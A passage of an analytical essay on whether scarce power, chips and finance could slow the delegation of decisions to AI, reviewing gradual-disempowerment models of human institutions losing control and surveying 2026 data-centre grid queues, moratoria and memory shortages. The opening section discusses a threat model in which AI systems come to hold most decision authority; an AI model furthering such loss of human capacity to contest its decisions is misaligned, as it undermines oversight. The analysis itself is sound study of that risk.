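Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the gradual disempowerment scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds that the feedback in both only reinforces the risks, and he considers this unrealistic. He proposes social brakes, such as strikes, sabotage, political movements against AI, and differences between countries' institutions. He grants in passing that physical and energy constraints will almost certainly apply to future AI, but he does not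 include them among his mechanisms. He also mentions a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama that allows for limited resources, but it describes AI systems improving themselves, not people handing functions to them.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, offers both a causal diagram and equations. In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is

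C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t))

Here C is the capacity of human institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend, and D is the share of decisions about resources that AI makes without human deliberation. u equals 1 in years when institutions leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 8 per cent a year and α at 9 per cent. D rises as C falls, and also when media systems amplify outrage and press officials to react quickly. D therefore approaches 100 per cent and C approaches zero. In the baseline, C passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Registers in which people can challenge AI decisions, together with guaranteed attention for serious problems, delay that point but do not remove it.

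The equations contain no term for power, compute or the cost of AI systems. Sahoo's argument does include scarcity, but for human institutions, because rebuilding their expertise costs money and that spending has to compete with AI systems that already perform better.

Suppose shortages impose a supply ceiling that holds D at one half for ever. Leaving disuse aside, human capacity then declines by 4 per cent a year instead of the 8 per cent under full delegation, and halves in 17 years instead of about 8. The cap only delays the loss, and capacity still ends at zero because the equation has no term that rebuilds it, although Sahoo expects capacity to recover under a thorough redesign of institutions. If people relearn skills when they have to use them, the model is too pessimistic on this point, and a cap could do more than delay the loss.

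*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a "Delegation Feedback Loop" for individuals. As AI becomes more capable, cheaper and easier to use, people hand more tasks to it. They practise less, their abilities decline, and they hand over still more. Evidence supports the individual links, but no long-term study has tested the whole loop. The loop as described has no step that reverses on its own. Higher AI prices would weaken the first link, but nothing in the loop raises prices.

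None of these accounts of disempowerment, then, has a loop in which scarce power, chips or finance slows delegation.

### Computing without delegation, delegation without computing

The models of computing, by contrast, leave out what the computation is used for. In the DNV simulation, demand depends on the number of internet users, the price and quality of the service, and what customers are willing to pay. The simulation treats a given amount of computation the same whether it is used to produce a holiday video or to decide an application for disability benefit. If the grid has only a quarter of the assumed power, it can show how many AI data centres go unbuilt, but not which jobs and decisions stay with people.

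| Model | Power | Chips | Finance | Functions handed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | A barrier, in a separate diagram | Drive growth | Drives growth | Absent |
| Özgün and colleagues | Can bind | Can bind | Profit margins only | Absent |
| AI Safety Camp, core loops | Absent | A target for regulation | Drives growth | Absent |
| Guliyeva and colleagues | Absent as a limit on AI | Absent | A share of industrial output | Absent |
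| Nachtrieb and Smith | Total energy resources | Absent | Absent from the simulation | Absent |
| Sahoo | Absent | Absent | Absent as a limit on AI | Share of decisions |
| *The Cognitive Divergence* | Absent | Absent | Cost of use, which falls | Range of tasks |

The price of AI work is the obvious link between the two halves. DNV's simulation produces a price for computation, and the individual feedback loop responds to cost. But a joint model would also need data on how much computing each function takes and which uses customers give up first when computing becomes expensive. If they give up videos and keep the benefit decisions, a severe shortage could halve the volume of AI work without changing the authority of AI systems. Sahoo's D measures authority, while DNV's capacity figures are at best a rough guide to volume, so they are not interchangeable.

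### Guesses that look precise

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that it makes guesses look like settled knowledge by turning poorly understood ideas into exact numbers. Sahoo's paper shows that the worry is reasonable. To test the idea that institutions lose the capacity for prevention, it traces US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and gives these sums as roughly 86 and 52 per cent of all federal spending. Federal spending runs to trillions of dollars, so the sums and the percentages cannot both be right. The 8 per cent parameter also looks exact, but it combines findings on manufacturing, prison privatisation and users of AI tools.

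The AI Safety Camp modellers reply that building a model made them more aware of what they did not know. Having to state their assumptions exactly enough to calculate with made them uncomfortable with some they had not noticed before. They distinguish modellers who treat the simulated curves as the main product from those, like themselves, who value the explicit causal structure and use the curves mainly to check its consistency.

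This is a good argument for drawing diagrams but a weaker one for publishing curves. The modellers admit that combining many uncertain claims makes the result somewhat arbitrary, and they revise the causal logic whenever an outcome seems implausible to them. This process can expose contradictions in the team's beliefs but cannot test those beliefs against the world. The team has left for later any test of which results hold up when the parameters vary.

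Economists and system dynamicists had the same quarrel over World3. Guliyeva and colleagues recount that the economist William Nordhaus dismissed its results in 1973 as "numerology" because nobody had estimated the equations from data. Forrester replied that Nordhaus had treated nonlinear relationships as linear and compared mismatched units, and that the model was meant to explore how policies work through feedback, not to forecast. Guliyeva and colleagues think later comparisons with real data have largely vindicated the model, but the comparisons they cite are less decisive. Herrington's, from 2021, found that data up to 2020 agreed best with two runs, one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with exceptionally fast technological progress, which does not.

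## Electricity: grid connections, generation and local consent

The public record is better for electricity than for chips or finance, because grid operators publish how much load has been proposed for connection and politicians announce pauses in press releases. When people and firms use more AI, companies plan more data centres (plus), which leads to more requests to the grid for power (plus). More requests lengthen the queue for connections and raise electricity bills to pay for new lines and power stations (plus). Longer queues and angrier customers lead to late or refused connections (plus). These reduce the new compute that companies can switch on (minus), and with less compute, people can use less AI (plus). The loop is balancing because it has only one minus link.

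The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, projected in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. One gigawatt (GW) of constant power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, amounts to 8.76 TWh a year, so the projected increase equals about 60 GW of constant demand. In Texas alone, companies had asked by June 2026 to connect 474 GW of large loads, about 90 per cent of it for data centres, according to *ERCOT Update* (2026) by Pablo Vegas, who heads the state's main grid operator, ERCOT. Data centres do not always run at full power, and the IEA's projection may be too low, but the Texas requests are several times the growth it projected for the whole world, so most of them cannot represent demand for this decade.

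### Why waiting matters more than price

At $80 per megawatt-hour, a 1 GW site that runs all year pays about $0.7 billion for electricity. Building the site costs far more. Duprey's *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* (2026) gives a price of $165 billion for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus that the software and cloud company Oracle intends to rent, and Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* gives a planned size of 2.45 GW. That is about $67 billion per gigawatt, or $6.7 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years without interest, which is more than nine times the electricity bill. Doubling the price of power would raise the owner's yearly costs by about a tenth. The $165 billion is a headline figure and may include equipment to be bought many years from now, but even if the true cost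 were half as much, doubling the price of power would add only about a sixth.

Grid charges have risen steeply but haven't changed this comparison much. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power stations to be available at times of peak demand. The price in its auctions rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27. At the higher price, these payments come to about $120 million a year for each gigawatt of demand.

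Doubling a site's electricity bill therefore makes its compute somewhat more expensive, whereas a year in the queue leaves the site with no compute for that year. Developers will pay a lot to avoid the wait. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that an audit of Texas data centres could delay 49.8 GW and cost the projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). That is up to $0.3 billion per gigawatt, or about five months of electricity, for a delay that ERCOT expected to last less than nine months.

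Higher electricity prices restrain data centres by turning local voters against them, because households notice increases that a data centre's owner could easily absorb. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, cites research by four North American universities which projects that data centres will raise average electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by 2030, and by as much as 57 per cent in some states. She also cites a survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, up from 42 per cent a year earlier.

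### How the Texas queue grew

The queue of large loads seeking connection to the Texas grid held 38 GW in September 2022, according to *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, lli-radar's compilation of the grid operator's slides. By autumn 2025 it had passed 200 GW, nearly three times its size eleven months earlier, as Henry reported in *Large Load Update*, a newsletter article for the Texas body that oversees grid reliability. In June 2026 it stood at 474 GW, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid had ever met.

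ERCOT designed its procedure for 40 to 50 projects, and ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy, grid regulators are close* describes it as bogged down by 225 new requests. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives figures for April 2026 that indicate most of the projects were at an early stage.

| Stage in April 2026 | Load in GW |
|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 |
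| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 |
| Requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

A place in the queue is cheap, because developers currently post security of only $50,000 per megawatt. That is $50 million for a gigawatt, less than a thousandth of the cost of building one implied by Project Jupiter's price tag. Developers have therefore been able to request the same power in several places and see which site worked out. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, now makes them disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas, prove they control the site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency, as Kern explains in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (2026). Kern also quotes Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, as saying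 that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

In June 2026 the commission let ERCOT study large projects together instead of one at a time. The first batch, called Batch Zero, would cover all qualifying loads of 75 megawatts (MW) or more, and ERCOT would tell each project how much power it could have in each year from 2028 to 2032. By late July about 205 GW looked eligible, still more than twice the grid's record peak demand. Another 315 projects had no qualifying study and dropped out. The Batch Zero results are due in April 2027.

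### The August pause and what followed

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre in the connection process before any more could go ahead. Abbott (2026) gave two main reasons in his letter: the risk to the grid and the failure of some data centres to answer a state survey of their water and power use. ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero study and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on.

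ERCOT (2026) described the scope of the pause in slides it showed the commission on 20 August. Seventeen large projects had finished every other step and now had to wait. Their combined peak demand over five years was 6.6 GW, more than all the large loads operating in April. But factories and other large loads besides data centres could still switch on, as could data centres between 25 and 75 MW. This medium-sized group had 157 projects totalling 8.8 GW in April, so the pause exempted more load than it held at the last step. ERCOT also kept preparing large projects whose developers hoped to start in early 2027, and did not ask to postpone the April results. The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in a note to clients, *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), that the order was not a moratorium.

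In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, then found that some permits were going through anyway, and the agency shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications. By mid-November it had returned to normal review, although ERCOT had not yet published any findings. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación, describes these events. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion project of Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

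Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passed protections for residents. She takes office on 19 January 2027. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) quotes an environmental policy specialist who thinks she can extend the pause largely on her own authority. She would probably need the legislature to end the industry's tax breaks and give communities a say over new sites, and Republicans still control the Senate. That may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a Republican senator, Charles Perry, has filed a bill on cooling, water, grid rules and tax breaks that would take effect in September 2027. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, the bill has enough joint authors to make a Senate majority.

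KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by early December 95 per cent of the audited projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let it publish their individual answers. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission meets to discuss them a week later.

How much a moratorium would stop depends on which stages of development it covers. Zeitlin, in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, cites the research firm Modo Energy's count of about 25 GW under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW that companies have only announced or begun to study. Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects already approved. If she spares those, nearly 30 GW can still go ahead. That is five times the large load operating in April, and it will take years to build.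 A ban on new permits would then affect compute mainly towards the end of the decade, and only if it outlasted the coming legislative session, which closes in May.

### Moratoria and the elections

New York went further than Texas in July 2026, becoming the first US state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centres. The moratorium lasts one year. Korolov cites a tracker that lists 127 other US jurisdictions with similar bans. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has an exceptionally dense cluster of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

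Opposition to data centres is the nearest real counterpart to the limiter in the AI Safety Camp model, which had to be fast and lasting to produce a cap. The opposition has been fast. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. A group with that purpose may count generously, and one quarter is a short record, but a fourfold rise in the yearly rate outpaces almost any estimate of growth in AI power.

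This limit is less certain to last. New York's ban expires after a year unless the state renews it, and Abbott's order came three months before an election. Developers can also afford to remove the main grievance, which is the effect on electricity bills. In June Abbott directed regulators to make data centres pay in full for the grid infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans From Data Center*, 2026). Power is a small part of a site's cost, so developers could accept such terms. Opponents would then lose their argument about bills but keep those about water, noise and land. The pressure that created this limit can therefore also weaken it, which makes slower growth more likely than a cap.

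Wilden's *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned US capacity faced new risk after the November elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Texas matters most because it accounts for a quarter of the planned US build-out, according to a CNN figure repeated in Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). But the 191 GW includes projects that may only face stricter conditions. Orennia also sells its data to energy investors, who are more likely to buy it when the outlook is uncertain.

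### How much planned capacity is late or lost

The most widely repeated estimate is that only half of planned data-centre capacity will open. The Week's *Data centers*, a digest of press commentary, gives the figure as 50 per cent "in the near term". Its opening source, Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, gives 50 to 60 per cent, but the digest omits the upper end of the range. Both credit the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Because the estimate covers only the near term, the capacity that does not open includes centres that open late as well as those that are never built.

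Goldman earns fees from financing companies in the industry and also advises investors who might bet against them, so its financial interest doesn't clearly favour one conclusion. The bigger weakness of its estimate is that it divides by announced plans. Developers gain from announcing large plans, because plans attract tenants and lenders, and nearly half of the US pipeline belongs to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg column that The Week summarises. If companies announce twice as much as they expect to build, a 50 per cent completion rate doesn't indicate a shortage.

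In 2025 the IEA estimated that strained grids put about 20 per cent of planned data-centre projects at risk of delay. It reported that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. The gap between this estimate and Goldman's later one does not measure how much conditions have worsened, because the IEA's covers only the grid, while Goldman's presumably also reflects shortages of labour, turbines and permits. The IEA advises governments on energy supply and has no stake in any particular site, though serious delays would strengthen its case for investing in grids.

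The most reliable numbers are the least dramatic. ERCOT's pause held seventeen projects, totaling 6.6 GW, at the last step. ERCOT counted that capacity itself, and anyone can check whether the projects switch on in 2027.

### Project Jupiter and the ways round the grid

A company that cannot get a grid connection can generate its own power, but it may then depend on a pipeline. Project Jupiter was to run on natural gas, but state regulators refused permits for its supply pipeline, delaying the pipeline to February 2027. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, invoking a contract clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control intervene. Oracle wants protection from paying rent if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening, and says it is not leaving the project. It had a commercial reason to send the notice whether or not the delay proves serious. Still,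 the trouble spread to the lenders. The project has an $18 billion loan, and Duprey reports that its financing debt trades below face value.

On-site turbines are nevertheless the most popular way around the limits of the grid. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is investing $3.4 billion in them, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. In two weeks of summer 2026, developers asked to connect another 14 GW of generation to the Texas grid, almost all of it gas, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026). Relying on turbines shifts the limit to turbine manufacturing, gas supply and air permits. Turbines are already in short supply, TechRadar reports that the conflict in the Middle East has pushed up the price of gas, and nearby residents complain about the noise. Democrats have also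 won control of both houses of Congress, which could make it harder for the Trump administration to exempt polluting plants from environmental rules.

Flexible load comes closer to removing the limit. A grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to shut down for the 1 per cent of hours when supply is tightest, about 88 a year, loses 1 per cent of its output. If those are the only tight hours, it adds nothing to the peak. Texas already requires large new loads to accept emergency cuts. Flexible load lets the existing grid serve more data centres without new power stations, but only up to a point. As more data centres use the idle capacity, supply is tight for more hours and each site has to shut down more often. Shutdowns also suit training better than services that customers expect to respond at once.

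Restarting closed nuclear plants adds only a little supply. The US government is to provide $4.4 billion in grants to restart three of them, Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa, with Microsoft and Google first in line for the power. Together they would supply a little over 2 GW, less than Project Jupiter alone would use, and few other closed reactors are in a condition to restart. New small reactors may not run until the mid-2030s. Buying power from an operating plant leaves less for other customers. Amazon wants half the output of a Texas nuclear plant, and regulators must decide by 12 December. Energy News Beat's *Amazon Wants Half of a Texas Nuclear Plant Behind the Meter* puts the modelled loss to the grid's reserve margin at under one percentage point, and ERCOT recommends approval if Amazon can be cut off within 30 minutes in an emergency.

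Companies can also build abroad, where they may meet the same opposition. Google had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after protests led to an environmental review. Building abroad still helps if a few countries have both spare power and a public willing to accept data centres. A domestic moratorium may therefore not limit AI use at home, since people can use models that run elsewhere.

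### Will power stop the build-out by 2030?

TechRadar reports pessimistic assessments from the insurance broker Howden and the technology consultancy Gartner. Howden found that US data centres' demand for power has grown by 19 per cent a year since 2000, while the grid has grown by 2 per cent a year. Gartner warned in June that new construction could halt by 2030. Both companies sell services that clients buy more of when they worry about risk, so the figures are worth checking.

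TechRadar's headline claim that demand exceeds supply tenfold does not follow from the two growth rates. Data centres used about 5 per cent of the grid in 2025. Growth of 19 per cent on that base took up about 1 per cent of the grid, while the grid grew by 2 per cent. If both rates continue, the yearly increase in data centres' demand will overtake the yearly expansion of the whole grid in about 2030. If other customers need half of the expansion, data centres' extra demand already takes up the rest. Howden's other figure, that data centres may have to find up to 58 per cent of their power elsewhere, matches five years of 19 per cent growth if the grid never supplies them with more than it does now. These calculations support a squeeze around the end of the decade but not a halt, because the grid would still be growing and companies could still add their own plants.

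Recent construction gives some support to the view that firms can pay their way past the limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks construction with satellite images and permits, finds that the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to its *AI data centers*. Kern notes that the projects now being built in Texas tend to have their own power and a customer. But the largest sites show what the richest and most determined builders can do, and their capacity can keep growing while ordinary projects wait. Money also does little when a permit is refused, as Oracle found.

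For a single project, the evidence fits a delay, typically of months to a few years. Almost every obstacle has an end date or can be overcome with money, and most of the projects that vanish from queues were speculative. For computing as a whole, the evidence fits slowing better. Grids expand by a few per cent a year, while demand from data centres grows several times as fast, and ways around the grid depend on turbines, gas and permits, whose supply also takes years to expand. In the growth model, slowing occurs when supply grows more slowly than demand. Nothing in the record suggests a cap, except within single counties or states, and so nothing suggests prevention.

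The estimate of slowing could be too high or too low, because nobody publishes the average time from a serious application to a working connection. If that time settles at three or four years, the limit is only a delay. The first good evidence should come in April 2027, when developers learn from the Batch Zero results how much of the power they requested will be available in 2028 and how much will not be available until 2032.

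## Chips: processors, memory and the factories that make them

A data centre with a grid connection still needs processors, and very few companies can make them. Production starts with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Factories called fabs turn the wafers into dies, small rectangles of finished circuitry. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic dies, the kind that do the calculating.

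A logic die can work only as fast as data reach it. AI processors therefore use high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC sets logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the largest designers of AI processors, all depend on the same few suppliers.

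| Step | Who controls it | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Years |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, about 90 per cent | Two years or more for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two years or more for a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About a year to double |
| Design of finished processors | Mainly Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Depends on the steps above |

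A processor order takes months even when every factory has room, because TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the processor ships. When the factories are full, buyers have to wait for new ones. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts the time to build and equip a factory at two years or more. According to an abstract published by the trade association SEMI, ordering machines and converting existing lines also take years.

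### A shortage that moves along the chain

The main limit on AI chip production has already changed once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the limit from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That growth eased the shortage, and high-bandwidth memory became the limit instead. New US export controls had just shut out Chinese buyers, which should have left more memory for everyone else, but by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly all of the supply.

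Logic dies may be the next constraint. In 2025 the four designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, without waiting for a new fab. If AI's need for wafers doubled every year and TSMC's output stayed the same, AI would use all of that output after about three years. Nvidia's next processors will also use a newer TSMC process, where AI will take a larger share of the capacity.

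Memory has much less of that reserve left. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports a projection that AI data centres will use about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM in 2026. If AI companies bought all the rest, leaving none for phones, cars or laptops, they would have only about 40 per cent more memory.

### A fast loop and a slow one

Chip shortages limit AI use by raising prices and lengthening waiting times. When people and firms use more AI, companies order more processors (plus), and processors and memory become more expensive and take longer to arrive (plus). That makes compute more expensive (plus), so firms use less AI or start later (minus). This is a balancing loop, like the one for electricity.

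A basic laptop memory chip cost $27.50 in October 2026, the nineteenth monthly record in a row and more than double the price a year earlier (Rojas 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). JP Morgan expects DRAM to end the year at five times its 2024 price, according to Engadget. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier. The figures cover different products and periods, so they don't contradict one another.

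The price of compute has risen far less. The hourly cost of renting an AI processor rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), published in May. One reason is that memory is a modest part of what a buyer pays. The four designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, of which roughly $30 billion went on high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia alone sold about 4.5 million AI processors that year. At $40,000 each, the approximate price of its B300, they would have brought in $180 billion. Doubling the price of the memory would therefore have added roughly a fifth to the price of the processors if the designers had passed on the full increase. This estimate is rough because many processors sold for less and servers contain other memory too.

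A company that expects to earn money from AI will pay a fifth more, but it cannot buy memory that nobody has made. As with electricity, the quantity therefore matters more than the price. The price determines who goes without, and so far that has mostly been buyers outside AI. Motorola halved the storage in its newest phone. W5 Technologies, an Arizona company that makes communications equipment for the armed forces, learned days before delivery that its supplier had diverted its servers to a "more important order". A memory shortage can thus hurt the rest of the economy considerably before it has much effect on AI.

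The slower loop works through the building of new factories. Higher memory prices raise the makers' profits (plus), the profits pay for new fabs (plus), the fabs produce more memory some years later (plus), and the added memory lowers prices (minus). This loop is also balancing, but it loosens the limit on AI, whereas the price loop enforces it. Prices react within weeks but fabs take years, so the shortage lasts until the new fabs are producing.

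### Why the makers may build too little

The growth-and-underinvestment archetype may explain why such a shortage persists. In the textbook case, growing demand uses up a firm's capacity, deliveries become late or expensive, and some customers leave. Demand then looks weaker, so the owners see less need to build, and capacity is still short when customers return. Owners who remember having built too much are even slower to expand.

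In the first quarter of 2023, the memory industry held 31 weeks of unsold stock, according to *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, a note from the semiconductor research firm TechInsights. CIGI describes memory makers as still wary of overinvesting and causing another collapse. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that producers put advanced products and profit ahead of volume.

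Memory makers' building plans are cautious compared with the growth of AI. The research firm Counterpoint expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent from 2026 to 2028, or about 22 per cent a year. A larger share of that capacity will go to high-bandwidth memory. A Samsung executive said in September that the share could approach 30 per cent in 2027, up from 20 per cent in 2026, and some forecasters expect almost 40 per cent by 2029. If total capacity keeps growing at 22 per cent a year, output of high-bandwidth memory would rise by about 80 per cent in 2027 and by about 40 per cent a year in 2028 and 2029. These rates are approximate because the forecasts may not all count capacity the same way, and a wafer may come to hold more memory.

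Customers are trying to remove the makers' reason for caution. Buyers and sellers, who used to rely on handshake agreements, now sign contracts of up to five years in which the buyer prepays 25 to 30 per cent or shares the cost of a new factory. Large customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and even for its EUV machines. Carl Kawaja, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, recalled Elon Musk saying that he had offered Samsung financing guarantees for new factories, and that Samsung's chairman replied that everyone else had offered the same. Samsung declined to comment.

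The textbook pattern fits this only in part. It assumes that makers can't see the real demand because some customers have given up buying. That has happened in consumer electronics, where companies have cut the memory in their products and PC shipments have fallen. AI companies are still waiting to buy, so the makers can see all of their demand. Fear of another glut probably explains why the makers entered 2025 with too little capacity. That explanation is weaker now that buyers share the risk, but it is still plausible. If a customer prepays 30 per cent of an order and then goes bankrupt, the maker is left with the other 70 per cent unpaid and a new fab. Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory, but it will receive the full amount only if the buyers can pay.

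Profit gives memory makers another reason to expand slowly. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 328 per cent from a year earlier and its operating profit rose 632 per cent, according to the Czech report *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* on Root.cz. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that suppliers and their shareholders benefit from the shortage. If three firms all earn more when none of them expands quickly, they don't need to conspire to expand slowly. But this motive doesn't prove that any firm has postponed a factory, since long construction times would cause much the same delay.

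### When the shortage might end

SK Hynix has forecast a shortage furthest into the future. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors in October 2026 that he expected demand to exceed supply through 2030, and one of the company's new plants, costing $13 billion, is not due to open until 2030. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and has said less about later years.

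Most forecasts from outside the companies centre on 2028. In the Counterpoint report *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, Hwang (2026) expects that year to be the turning point because a new group of factories will start up. In *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, for the consultancy Gartner, Masters (2026) also expects no real rebalancing before 2028, but expects DRAM supply to remain tight through 2030. IDC expects the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in some segments, though not indefinitely. CSIS thought SK Hynix's new facilities were unlikely to help before late 2027.

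These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because new factories can start to close the gap in 2028 and still not have closed it in 2030. The forecasters' interests differ more. A memory maker that persuades its customers of a long shortage can more easily get five-year contracts at high prices, so SK Hynix's date deserves the most suspicion. It is also unclear how much the company has sold. Hindustan Times reports that SK Hynix's DRAM and high-bandwidth memory are sold out through 2029. Root.cz, citing the company's results, makes a much weaker claim that is closer to the company's own account: long-term deals cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Research firms sell to both buyers and sellers of memory, so they have less reason to favour a late date, although a lasting crisis also helps them sell reports.

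The makers could also build too much capacity. If several of them open factories between 2028 and 2030 and AI companies have by then cut their orders, the shortage would turn into a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of future overcapacity. A glut would make compute cheap, and firms that had postponed handing work to AI could then do so quickly.

### How fast compute is growing, and who gets it

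The supply of AI computing has kept growing very fast despite the shortage. Analysts count it in units of Nvidia's H100, a processor that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports Epoch's earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. The earlier figure goes back to 2022 and includes the surge that followed the launch of ChatGPT, so the drop doesn't show that the memory shortage slowed growth in 2026.

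Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the roughly 20 million that all makers had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI processors, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from better chips. Google managed this increase during the worst memory shortage in decades, so a buyer of its size can still expand quickly.

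Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the compute then in operation, and the laboratories that build the leading models (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those within Google and Meta) together probably used under half. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, because only OpenAI has published its total capacity.

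Much of the compute outside the leading laboratories runs systems that attract less attention. Meta's algorithms for choosing advertisements and posts used about half of its compute in mid-2025. An algorithm that decides what appears in people's Instagram feeds does a job that editors used to do for newspapers, so a good deal of authority can be delegated to systems outside those laboratories.

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. A laboratory can grow faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic did so in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute the year before. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's compute now and keep growing a third faster than the total, they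 will hold 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip factories allow. Until then, a limit on the world's chips holds back smaller buyers more than it does the companies whose systems are most likely to take over people's work.

### Export controls as a test of scarcity

The United States has imposed a chip shortage on China while the rest of the world keeps building, so China is the nearest thing to an experiment on the effects of a shortage. Export controls prevent ASML from selling EUV machines there and restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory and the best processors. The simulation by Özgün and colleagues cannot represent a shortage in one country, because it treats chip production as a single worldwide supply.

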